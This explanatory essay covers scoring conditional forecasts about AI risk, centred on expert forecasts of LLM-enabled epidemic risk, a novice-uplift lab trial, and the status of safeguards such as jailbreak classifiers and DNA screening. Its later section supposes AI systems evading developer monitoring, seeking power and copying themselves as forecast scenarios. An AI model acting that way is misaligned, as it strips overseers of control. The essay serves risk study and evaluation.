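An evaluator can combine these judgments using Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which evidence should change a probability. Suppose that when X arrives, the evaluator considers three possibilities: Y follows after a short lag, with a mean of 3 years; Y follows after a long lag, with a mean of 15 years; or there is no link and Y never comes. The evaluator gives these probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and uses the exponential distribution from the earlier examples for both lags.

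Eight years pass without Y. The evaluator multiplies each prior probability by the chance of seeing no Y for that long, then divides each of the three products by their sum, 0.411.

| Possibility | Prior | Chance of no Y in 8 years | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short lag (mean 3 years) | 0.5 | e^(−8/3) = 0.069 | 0.035 | 0.08 |
| Long lag (mean 15 years) | 0.3 | e^(−8/15) = 0.587 | 0.176 | 0.43 |
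| No link | 0.2 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.49 |

Eight years without the predicted outcome have nearly ruled out the short lag, which was initially the most probable explanation. They have done much less to separate the long lag from no link, because a wait of that length is only 1/0.587 = 1.7 times as likely if there is no link as it is if the lag is long. After 15 years without the outcome, the posteriors would be 0.01 for the short lag, 0.35 for the long lag and 0.64 for no link, so the long lag would still be plausible.

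An evaluator can learn more by looking for a place without the obstacle than by waiting. Suppose that if the link is real, Y has a 60 per cent chance of having appeared there by now, however long the lag is elsewhere. If there is no link, suppose there is still a 10 per cent chance of seeing something that looks like Y but has another cause. These figures are invented, and in practice they would be the hardest part to agree on.

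| Possibility | After 8 years | If Y appears where the obstacle is absent | If Y is missing there too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short lag | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Long lag | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| No link | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.68 |

If Y is missing there too, the odds of no link against a long lag rise by a factor of 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. Another 12 years without Y would have the same effect, since e^(12.2/15) = 2.25. If Y does appear there, the odds move by a factor of six in favour of the long lag, whereas waiting without Y can only move them towards no link.

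The result also depends on the priors. Someone who began with priors of 0.60, 0.39 and, for no link, 0.01 would after eight years give no link a 4 per cent chance, the long lag 82 per cent and the short lag 15 per cent. That person could go on saying for decades that only the timing was off, without breaking any rule of probability. The evaluator should therefore ask forecasters to write down their priors when X arrives, including the chance that there is no link.

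Electricity alone is a poor basis for setting these priors. People remember its long lag because the gains eventually came, while few remember inventions whose promised effects never arrived. A fair set of past cases would include both kinds, and would probably justify a higher prior for no link than electricity alone would.

The difference between a long lag and no link may not matter much to someone making a decision. Suppose a student's plans depend on whether Y comes within five years. When X arrived, the chance of that was 49 per cent under the original priors. After eight years without Y, it is 19 per cent. It rises to 32 per cent if Y has appeared where the obstacle is absent, and falls to 12 per cent if it hasn't. Even at 32 per cent, the student should plan for Y not to arrive in time, although the forecaster may still be right about the link.

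## An AI-risk forecast whose condition was met early

A forecast about language models and epidemics includes a named test, a probability, and a year for the outcome, which is nearly everything that the forecasts about speech, radiology and translation lacked. A model passed the test only months after the experts answered. The forecast is still very hard to score because the outcome is rare.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. According to TIME, the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025. Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a median expert estimate of 0.3 per cent.

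The institute also asked how the risk would change in 13 scenarios in which language models reached some capability. In one, models matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. For that scenario, the median expert put the risk at 1.5 per cent, five times the original estimate, and the superforecasters answered similarly.

The two figures are consistent only if the experts thought the scenario unlikely. The overall risk, P(Y), is at least P(X) × P(Y|X), so a forecaster who says 0.3 per cent overall and 1.5 per cent given X can't have given X more than a 20 per cent chance (0.3/1.5). Once X has happened, the forecast to evaluate is 1.5 per cent, because the 0.3 per cent no longer represents that forecaster's view.

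### The test, the team and the date

AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes the test as 322 multiple-choice questions developed with 57 virologists. The questions concern practical laboratory work, such as finding out why an experiment failed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, considers the test much more informative about real risk than other common biology benchmarks, partly because it targets tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up by doing the work.

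Virologists averaged about 22 per cent on questions matched to their own specialities, while OpenAI's model o3, released in April 2025, scored about 44 per cent on the test. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models ten times each and also found that o3 did twice as well as expert virologists on the questions without images. The best model score on those questions had more than quadrupled since November 2022.

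The forecast's condition refers to a team, which may do better than its members alone. The institute and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, therefore compared o3 with teams of virologists and found that it already matched a group of top performers. Most participants in the survey, answering about two months earlier, had not expected this until after 2030, so the typical forecast of when AI would reach this capability was wrong by at least five years.

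The published wording of the condition varies slightly. The institute's main findings refer to AI "matching the performance of the top team of experts", which a tie would satisfy. Its chart of expected dates instead shows when participants thought AI would "outperform the top-performing team out of five teams of virologists", which rules out a tie.

The condition also has a date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a memo on the same study, makes the 2028 estimates conditional on models reaching the specified test results between January and March 2026. The condition was met as written, although a very literal evaluator could object that o3 achieved its result a year too soon. But the model still had the ability in early 2026, and developers had released stronger ones by then, which also makes the difference between matching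 and outperforming unimportant. Whether the condition was met as intended depends on whether the experts meant a test score or real help to people in a laboratory.

The outcome year is fixed, so meeting the condition early did not bring the deadline forward. People instead had more time with capable models before 2028 than the experts were asked to assume, which should, if anything, raise the risk.

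In July 2025, TIME covered the study under the headline *Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict*. Its first sentence compared the risk with that of "just a year ago". The experts had stated what they would believe about 2028 if a model passed the test. They had not compared the risk with the previous year's, and nobody had yet asked them again after a model passed.

### What happened when beginners used the models

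An AI model that scores well on a test can raise the risk of an epidemic only if it helps people do something they couldn't do before. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argues that a quiz is therefore not enough, and that evaluators need trials that compare people using AI with people using only the internet. Active Site, a non-profit that measures AI's capabilities in biology, ran the largest public trial of this kind in the summer of 2025.

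For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together model how a scientist rebuilds a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were low-risk, and the scientists who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

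The available models included o3, which had met the forecast's condition. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the models ran without safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests. The trial therefore came close to testing the link between the condition and the first step towards the outcome.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did, as did five of the 76 without. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 other people to predict these results, and *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports their median forecasts.

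| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Chance is very unlikely to explain the miss in the model group. If the true success rate had been 27 per cent, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million.

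The trial is much less conclusive about how much the models helped. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.24 to 2.62. The median forecasts imply a ratio of 27/12, or 2.25, which is within that interval. Even if ten people in the model group had succeeded, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant. So the forecasters were clearly wrong about how many beginners would succeed, but may have been less wrong about how much models improve a beginner's chances.

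The virologists overestimated the success rates the most, but their two medians imply a ratio of only 1.33. This is close to the 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62) that Hong and colleagues estimated when they pooled all five of the trial's tasks for greater precision. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

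Other results also suggest a modest benefit. On one of the core tasks, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group (p = 0.059). The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because the same people worked through the steps in order, and someone who got ahead early would probably stay ahead.

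Part of the gap between o3's test score and these results comes from the users. In a test, the model is given a precise question and its answer is marked, whereas a beginner has to work out what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong, and carry out the steps by hand. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, the trial's co-author Luca Righetti notes that 40 per cent of participants never uploaded an image, although a picture of a failing experiment might have helped the model find the fault. The models also made mistakes, and on one task they often recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with models came to think the models helped them less, while those without came to think models would have helped them more.

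*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a computer-based trial, found a much larger effect. Beginners answered biology questions with or without language models. Their accuracy was about 5 per cent without models and over 17 per cent with them, and the researchers estimate that models made beginners 4.16 times as accurate. According to Scale AI, which ran the study with SecureBio and university researchers, beginners with models outperformed trained experts on several of the tests. The models scored even higher when they answered alone.

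The commentary *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) considers the two trials together, which allows a useful but rough comparison. Models made beginners about four times as good at answering questions, but perhaps 1.4 times as good at a typical laboratory task. Much of the benefit did not carry over from answering questions to doing experiments, though how much is uncertain because the studies used different tasks and scoring.

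Righetti warns that a trial can understate what models will do outside it. People get better at using models with practice, and other companies build tools on top of them. Developers released four new frontier models during the trial, and the models available in late 2026 are far stronger than o3. But the trial gave participants an equipped laboratory and models without their usual safeguards, so in those respects their task was easier than real misuse would be.

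After learning the results, the median forecaster was cautious, expecting 7 per cent of the model group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11 per cent with 2030 models. Forecasters in the original survey had expected models to reach the test score five years later than they did, while the 77 overestimated what beginners could do with a model that had reached it. A forecaster who corrects only for that overestimate may again underestimate how quickly models improve.

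### Why the later panel did not say 1.5 per cent

The 77 people who forecast the trial also estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Active Site first approached the institute in August 2025, so the panel answered at least four months after o3 met the condition. The panel's median estimate was 0.3 per cent, but it would have been about 1.5 per cent if the panel had reasoned as the original experts said they would.

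Three months later, 65 of them answered again, this time knowing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

The trial explains that fall, but not why the estimate was so low to begin with. Nobody on the panel knew the result when they made the first estimate, and at that point they still expected more than a quarter of the people with models to succeed.

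One possible reason is that the institute asked different people. A quarter of the trial panel gave 0.005 per cent or less and a quarter gave 1 per cent or more, a 200-fold difference, so another group could easily have produced a different median. But three-quarters of the panel gave 1 per cent or less, so a group with a median of 1.5 per cent would be unusual. A new survey of the original experts would settle this. In July 2025 TIME reported that the institute planned one, to find out whether their estimates had risen as they had said they would.

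The definition of the outcome also differed, but this does not explain why the trial panel's probability was lower. The original survey counted epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths. The panel's question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage, and it explicitly included accidental releases. This broader definition should have made the panel's probability higher.

The panel may also have learned other things since early 2025 that lowered its estimate of the risk. That would defend the original forecast, since P(Y|X) only has to equal a forecaster's later estimate if X is all that the forecaster has learned. But a fall from 1.5 to 0.3 per cent would have taken a lot of good news. The trial result surprised most of the panel and reduced the median by a factor of about 1.5. It would take about four reductions of that size to produce the full fall, which is a factor of five. New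 safeguards are the most obvious explanation, though developers and governments had introduced only some of those that the original experts considered.

The remaining explanation is that the original experts took the test score for a strong sign of real help when it was a weak one. Their answers can be compared with those the trial panel gave when the institute asked it to imagine a repeat of the trial with different results.

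| Supposition | Panel | Median risk in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Models match a top team on the virology test | Original experts | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | Original experts | 1.25% |
| Half of a trial's participants complete the core tasks | Trial panel | 1.3% |
| A quarter complete them with models, 5% without | Trial panel | 0.7% |
| Only 5% complete them | Trial panel | 0.3% |

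Both panels put the risk at about 1.3 per cent if half of beginners could actually do the work, but the figure for the test stands out. If a test score affects the risk only by showing how many people can do the work, the risk given the score is an average of the risks at each level of ability, weighted by how likely each level is. That average can exceed 1.25 per cent only if passing the test means it is likely that more than half of non-experts can make a virus. In the trial, 5 per cent of people completed a simpler set of tasks.

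The experts may have had other routes in mind, since a model that passes the test might also help trained biologists, whom the trial did not study. Passing it by early 2026 would also have suggested that AI was advancing much faster than they expected, and medians from different questions need not be exactly consistent. But it is hard to believe that a good score on a multiple-choice test is more dangerous than the ability it is meant to indicate, and this looks like the main reason for the gap. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) avoided the problem by making a similar increase in risk depend on a trial result instead of a benchmark.

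A smaller part of the gap is still unexplained. Before the trial, the panel expected a success rate of 27 per cent with models and estimated the risk at 0.3 per cent. Yet when the institute asked it to suppose a success rate of 25 per cent, its median risk estimate was 0.7 per cent. This may be partly because the supposed result differed more between the groups than the panel had expected. The question itself may account for the rest, because people asked how news would change their estimate are likely to feel that it should change. If so, conditional forecasts collected in this way will tend to overstate the effect of their conditions.

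### Which of the forecast safeguards exist

The original experts also estimated how far safeguards could reduce the risk. For the scenario in which AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate fell from 1.25 per cent to 0.4 per cent with a set of safeguards in place. The baseline risk was 0.3 per cent, so the safeguards would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points added by AI, or about nine-tenths.

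The set had three parts, and by late 2026 only one was clearly in place.

| Safeguard in the forecast | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into answering requests it should refuse | In use at leading developers | Anthropic's measures of May 2025; similar systems at other leading laboratories |
| A requirement to keep the weights of frontier models private | Not in place | Anyone could still adapt open models in July 2026 |
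| Laws in major economies that make DNA and RNA suppliers screen customers and orders | No general requirement found | No legal duty in July 2025; campaigners were still asking for one in 2026 |

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include classifiers that monitor conversations and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and security measures that make it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need these safeguards, but could not rule it out. The forecast did not prompt them, because the institute published its study after the release. The biosecurity organisation NTI reported in the winter of 2025–26 that leading laboratories had systems to prevent such misuse and were continually updating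 them.

In the computer-based trial, nearly 90 per cent of participants met no meaningful barrier from the models' safeguards, according to Scale AI. Many of the test questions they were answering resemble ordinary science, so a classifier aimed at weapons might reasonably have let them through. The result doesn't show how the safeguards would work against an attacker, but an evaluator can't assume that they work as well as the experts supposed.

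One company's classifiers also do not affect models that people run on their own computers. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that anyone could use and adapt open models in private, outside any regulation. Such models may be well past the level in the forecast. In its results on virology and pathogen knowledge, November's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes scores of 60 to 61 per cent for GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max. These models come from Chinese developers that have published the weights of many of their systems. The report cautions that the Virology Capabilities Test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge, not the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

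The screening requirement would add a check outside the models. Companies that make DNA and RNA to order would have to compare each order with known dangerous sequences and establish who the customer is. TIME reported in July 2025 that no law required this. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) cites a 2026 open letter supporting mandatory screening and record-keeping, which suggests that its signatories still lacked the law they wanted. Some companies screen voluntarily, but an attacker would look for one that doesn't, and the forecast assumed a legal duty in the major economies.

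It would therefore be wrong to claim that safeguards have brought the risk down to 0.4 per cent. That figure depends on all three parts, and we can't tell from it how much each contributed. It also depends on half of non-experts being able to make influenza virus, and nothing in the trial comes near that. For both reasons, the conditional forecast does not apply for now.

Existing safeguards also make the 1.5 per cent forecast harder to evaluate. The forecast specified a test score but not which protections would be in place, so each expert must have assumed something about them. If 2028 passes without an epidemic, an expert who assumed no protections could say that ASL-3 and similar measures prevented one, and an evaluator could not check what that expert had assumed.

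### Why quiet years prove so little

The forecast covers only 2028, so there was no outcome to score as of late 2026. Waiting until the end of 2028 will help very little in evaluating it.

| | Forecast of 0.3% | Forecast of 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to a quiet year | 0.997 | 0.985 |
| Brier score after a quiet year | 0.000009 | 0.000225 |
| Brier score after an epidemic | 0.994 | 0.970 |
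| Log score after a quiet year | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| Log score after an epidemic | 5.81 | 4.20 |

A year without an epidemic favours the 0.3 per cent forecast by 0.997/0.985, a factor of only 1.012. If both figures stand for a constant yearly risk, the factor multiplies with each further quiet year. To favour 0.3 per cent by 20 to 1, an evaluator would need n quiet years in a row, where

(0.997/0.985)ⁿ = 20, so n = ln 20 / ln(0.997/0.985) ≈ 247.

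Even if the true risk is 0.3 per cent a year, the chance of at least one epidemic within 247 years is 52 per cent. A single epidemic would favour the 1.5 per cent forecast over the 0.3 per cent figure by five to one, which would cancel the evidence from about 133 years without an epidemic.

The same problem arises when forecasters disagree much more. One member of the trial panel said 0.005 per cent and another said 1 per cent, a 200-fold difference, yet it would take about 300 quiet years to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1. This is because the strength of the evidence from a quiet year depends on the difference between the two probabilities, which is small when both are small. An epidemic would favour the higher estimate by 200 to 1, the ratio of the two probabilities.

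Proper scoring rules still work in principle, but here they give forecasters almost no incentive to do extra research. If the true risk is 1.5 per cent, a forecaster who reports 0.3 per cent has an expected Brier score that is worse by only (0.015 − 0.003)², or 0.000144. But the difference matters a great deal to a government, because raising the risk of an epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths by 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

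If an epidemic did occur, evaluators would learn more from its cause than from the fact that it happened. Suppose that the forecasts of 0.3 and 1.5 per cent both include a 0.27 per cent chance of an epidemic without help from AI, such as one caused by an ordinary laboratory accident. The remaining 0.03 and 1.23 per cent are the chances of an epidemic in which AI helped. An epidemic from an ordinary accident would not favour either forecaster, while one in which AI helped would favour the higher forecast by 41 to 1. This split is invented, but every forecast about AI and epidemics implies some such split. An evaluator who counts only epidemics would credit the 1.5 per cent forecast for an accident that had nothing to do with language models.

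Forecasts of intermediate steps can be tested much sooner. In the Active Site trial, the superforecasters' median forecast of the model group's success rate was 16 per cent, and the whole panel's was 27 per cent. If these were exact success rates, the result of four successes among 77 people would be about 3,500 times as likely at 16 per cent as at 27 per cent. Forecasters allow for a range of possible rates, which would make this ratio much smaller, but eight weeks of laboratory work would still distinguish the two forecasts better than a century without epidemics. The trial cost $1.9 million, and Righetti would like to see such a trial about every six months.

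However, people who forecast the trial well may not forecast an epidemic well, because the risk of an epidemic also depends on things a laboratory trial cannot measure, such as how many people would try to cause one and how often the authorities would stop them. The 15 people who best predicted what beginners would achieve in the trial gave a median risk estimate of 0.18 per cent before they saw the results and 0.10 per cent afterwards, lower than the panel as a whole. But before the results, a quarter of this group put the risk at 0.01 per cent or less and another quarter put it at about 0.7 per cent or more, a difference of more than 70-fold.

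## Writing conditional forecasts about AI risk

The experts who forecast AI's effect on epidemics named a test, a probability and a year, but their forecast is still hard to evaluate because they didn't state which safeguards they assumed, and the test turned out to be a weak sign of the ability that worried them. Most public statements about AI risk are much vaguer. Forecasters can avoid many of these problems when drafting a forecast, but they have to replace one sentence with about ten questions.

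### Rewriting one sentence

The sentence "If AI automates AI research, we will soon lose control of it" resembles many public warnings, and nobody could score it. The probabilities below are invented to show how the parts of a better version fit together.

The drafter should first decide how to test whether the condition has been met, and who will run the test. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, offers a possible starting point. Its threshold for automated research is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. But Anthropic itself judges whether its models have crossed this threshold, and outsiders can't test the first criterion by replacing its staff with models.

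A forecast needs a condition that outsiders can check. For example, the condition could be that an independent evaluator reports by the end of 2028 that an AI system has completed at least 20 of 40 unpublished research projects, without human help and at no more than five times the cost of a human team. The forecast should name the evaluator and a substitute in case the evaluator closes, and specify how many attempts are allowed at each project.

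"Lose control" could mean anything from a chatbot ignoring an instruction to the end of human government. In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) turned a similar idea into a question with a clear answer. It resolves as yes if an AI system seeks power, for example by taking control of financial accounts, infiltrating important systems or spreading copies of itself, and developers then have to try to disable or destroy it at a cost of more than $5 million.

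Their question writers also looked for hypothetical cases that a draft question would count wrongly. Here, a developer might shut down a system that misbehaved in a staged test, so the forecast should exclude staged tests. A developer might also hide a real incident, which no wording can prevent, so the forecast should cover only incidents that become public and name a panel to settle disputes.

A forecaster can replace "soon" with probabilities for the lag between a system passing the test and an incident. For example, the forecaster might give an incident an 8 per cent chance within one year, 18 per cent within three years and 30 per cent within ten, with a 60 per cent chance that it never happens. The remaining 10 per cent covers later dates. "Never" also needs a date, such as "not by 2100", because otherwise nobody could settle it.

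An incident could also happen if no system passes the test. A window that starts when a system passes has no starting date in that case, so the comparison needs fixed dates. Suppose the chance of an incident in 2029–2031 is 15 per cent if a system passes by the end of 2028 and 5 per cent if none does. If a pass has a 40 per cent chance, the overall chance of an incident is

0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.09.

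A forecaster who gives probabilities of 15 and 5 per cent for the two branches but 20 per cent overall has made a mistake, because the overall probability must be a weighted average of the two. If the branches have almost the same probability, the condition has little bearing on the outcome. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide to a forecasting tool, calls this "a real finding".

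The forecaster may also be assuming that developers will let such systems change their own training code without a person approving each change. If the forecaster states this assumption in advance and gives it a probability, say 70 per cent, they can't bring it up for the first time after the forecast turns out to be wrong.

Next comes an intermediate indicator. By the end of 2029, for example, an outside report might document an AI system evading its developer's monitoring during real work. Suppose this has a 35 per cent chance if a system passes the test, and would raise the chance of an incident from 15 to 35 per cent. If no such report appears, the chance of an incident must then fall to

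(0.15 − 0.35 × 0.35) / 0.65 = 0.04.

Anyone who would worry more after a warning sign must worry less without one, and writing down both numbers makes this explicit.

A forecast also needs separate branches for different safeguards. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development activities and to have AI search them for concerning behaviour. The forecast could give an incident an 8 per cent chance if an outside auditor confirms that the developer keeps such logs and a 22 per cent chance otherwise. If the two cases are equally likely, the overall chance is again 15 per cent. An evaluator can then score the branch whose condition was met.

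Finally, the forecaster should state in advance how the results will change their beliefs. After three years without an incident, the chance of "never" should rise from 60 per cent to 0.60/0.82, or 73 per cent. Stating this beforehand makes it harder for the forecaster to dismiss three quiet years as meaningless or for a critic to treat them as a refutation.

People who disagree about AI risk can write conditional forecasts together. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, theoretical arguments mostly did not persuade the sceptics, but real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their views. The worried group would become less worried if years of progress passed without a particular set of such capabilities appearing.

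| Question | Probability |
|---|---|
| An AI system passes the research test by the end of 2028 | 40% |
| Incident in 2029–2031, if no system passes | 5% |
| Incident in 2029–2031, if a system passes | 15% |
| The same, with audited logs / without them | 8% / 22% |
| The same, if a report of evaded monitoring appears by the end of 2029 / does not | 35% / 4% |
| Such a report appears, if a system passes | 35% |
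| Developers let AI change training code without approval, if a system passes | 70% |
| Incident within 1 / 3 / 10 years of a pass | 8% / 18% / 30% |
| No incident by 2100, if a system passes | 60% |

### Choosing the intermediate questions

A forecaster could think of hundreds of intermediate indicators, and most would reveal little about the outcome. McCaslin and colleagues developed conditional trees to find the useful ones. In a conditional tree, each node is a possible event, and each link shows how much that event would change the probability of what comes after it.

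The researchers interviewed 21 experts, most of them very worried about AI, and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would substantially change that estimate. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how likely they would consider extinction if the event did or did not happen.

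The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. The Brier score offers a simple way to see how this works. Someone who gives an outcome a probability of p expects a score of p(1 − p). Learning whether an indicator occurred improves the expected score by the variance of the updated probability, so the share of uncertainty that it removes is

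variance of the updated probability / p(1 − p).

In the example, a report of evaded monitoring has a 35 per cent chance of appearing. The probability of an incident would rise from 15 to 35 per cent if it appears and fall to 4 per cent if it doesn't. Learning which happens would remove, on average, about 17 per cent of the uncertainty. A more dramatic event might raise the probability to 90 per cent but have only a 2 per cent chance of happening. Learning whether it happens would remove about 9 per cent of the uncertainty, because it probably won't happen and its absence changes the probability little.

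In the study, the most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response. By the researchers' own measure, it reduced uncertainty about extinction by 6.3 per cent, compared with 0.28 per cent for the best of ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025).

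These figures show what eight people expected to learn, and people may not change their minds as they predict. The later panel on AI and epidemics suggests that hypothetical news can change forecasts more than real news does. McCaslin and colleagues proposed checking whether forecasters update as expected when the questions begin to resolve in 2030. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast extinction with and without each of four of the indicators.

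The method takes a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview. AI can now do some of this work. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) built a system in which AI agents with web access wrote 1,499 forecasting questions and resolved them several months later. Such a system could maintain a large set of indicators with little human effort, though someone still has to decide which outcome the indicators should help predict.

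### From a trial result to a yearly risk

Righetti's model of bioterrorism uses intermediate steps to connect a measurable condition to a rare outcome. It covers only epidemics caused deliberately by individuals or very small groups. The condition has two parts, and a randomised trial could test each. AI must raise the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory by 10 percentage points, for example from 1 to 11 per cent. It must also help such graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory.

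If both hold and nobody adds safeguards, Righetti estimates that the yearly risk of an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. The model multiplies the number of people in each of three groups by the share who could make a virus, the share who would get past the authorities and other obstacles, and the share who would try in a given year. It then adds the three results and multiplies the total by the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, about 20 per cent.

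| Central estimates, without AI → with AI | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would try each year, per million | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Because the steps are separate, a reader can see where the increase comes from. Multiplying the central estimates gives 0.16 per cent without AI and 1.14 per cent with it, close to Righetti's figures, which come from simulations. This calculation assumes that about two-thirds of the PhDs and a quarter of the others get past the obstacles. Righetti's tables label these as the shares who would be stopped, but the published totals fit much better if they are the shares who get through.

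| Change, added in turn | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| No help from AI | 0.16% |
| More graduates can make a virus | 0.47% |
| More PhDs and other people can too | 0.69% |
| More people try | 1.14% |

The laboratory trial would measure only the first of these changes, which accounts for about a third of the increase. Nearly half comes from Righetti's assumption that more people would try if they knew AI made success more likely. The exact split depends on the order of the steps, because the factors multiply, but the assumption clearly needs its own question. Help with planning doesn't visibly change the numbers because Righetti assumes that it only offsets the lower ability of the additional people who can now make a virus.

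Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model. Their median estimates, which rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, were slightly lower than Righetti's. They had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. Righetti's 90 per cent interval for the risk with AI is also very wide, from 0.15 to 13 per cent.

The condition is still much easier to check than the outcome. In the 2025 laboratory trial with beginners, the group with AI did no better than the other group on the main measure, so the trial showed no sign of a 10-point gain from the models of that time. A trial with late-2026 models could produce a different result within months, whereas checking the outcome by waiting for epidemics could take centuries.

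### Agreeing on credit in advance

Two forecasters can also agree beforehand how much a result should count as evidence for one of them over the other. The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky did this for a forecast about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16 per cent, and after an email exchange Christiano treated this as exactly 16.

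Yudkowsky and Christiano measured credit in bits. A forecaster gained one bit over the other by giving twice as high a probability to what happened. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84) = 0.13 bits. The terms were fair because each man, by his own probability, expected to gain a little on average, 0.04 bits for Christiano and 0.05 for Yudkowsky.

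Christiano first suggested that readers who trusted both men equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight after a gold medal. A commenter objected that this was far too much for a question neither had studied closely, and Christiano largely agreed. The bits measure how well each did on this question, and readers can judge separately how far that should affect their trust in the two men's other forecasts.

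Yudkowsky also clarified the condition in advance. The challenge under discussion required developers to release the AI publicly before the contest. He considered this an irrelevant obstacle and forecast only that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Without that clarification, the result might have led to an argument about whether unreleased systems counted.

In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. A commenter later reported that a betting market on the question had resolved as yes, with Christiano confirming the result. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little about progress, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was much harder. Christiano had already written that he would change his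 mind less if an AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems.

The bet didn't specify what should follow from the medal, so it tested a forecast about a capability, not a conditional forecast. Christiano came close to making a conditional forecast when he wrote that gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent. Given his 8 per cent probability of gold, this implies about 24 per cent without it, since (0.25 − 0.08 × 0.40)/0.92 = 0.24. But the post doesn't define transformative AI, and Yudkowsky gave no corresponding figure. With a definition and a forecast from Yudkowsky, they could also have agreed on how to assign credit for the 2040 outcome.

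### Whether past lags should set the window

Electricity took decades to transform factories, and better software has not yet reduced the need for radiologists. Whether a forecast about AI risk should allow a similarly long time depends mainly on how many people and institutions have to change before the harm can happen.

Past lags are a reasonable starting point if the harm requires wide adoption, as it would if governments gradually handed most of their decisions to software. Institutions still move slowly. In February, Anthropic (2026) reported that government action on AI safety had been slow during three years of rapid advances in capability. Reliability also remains an obstacle. The models in the 2025 trial did well on virology questions, but they made mistakes in the laboratory that beginners could not always recognise.

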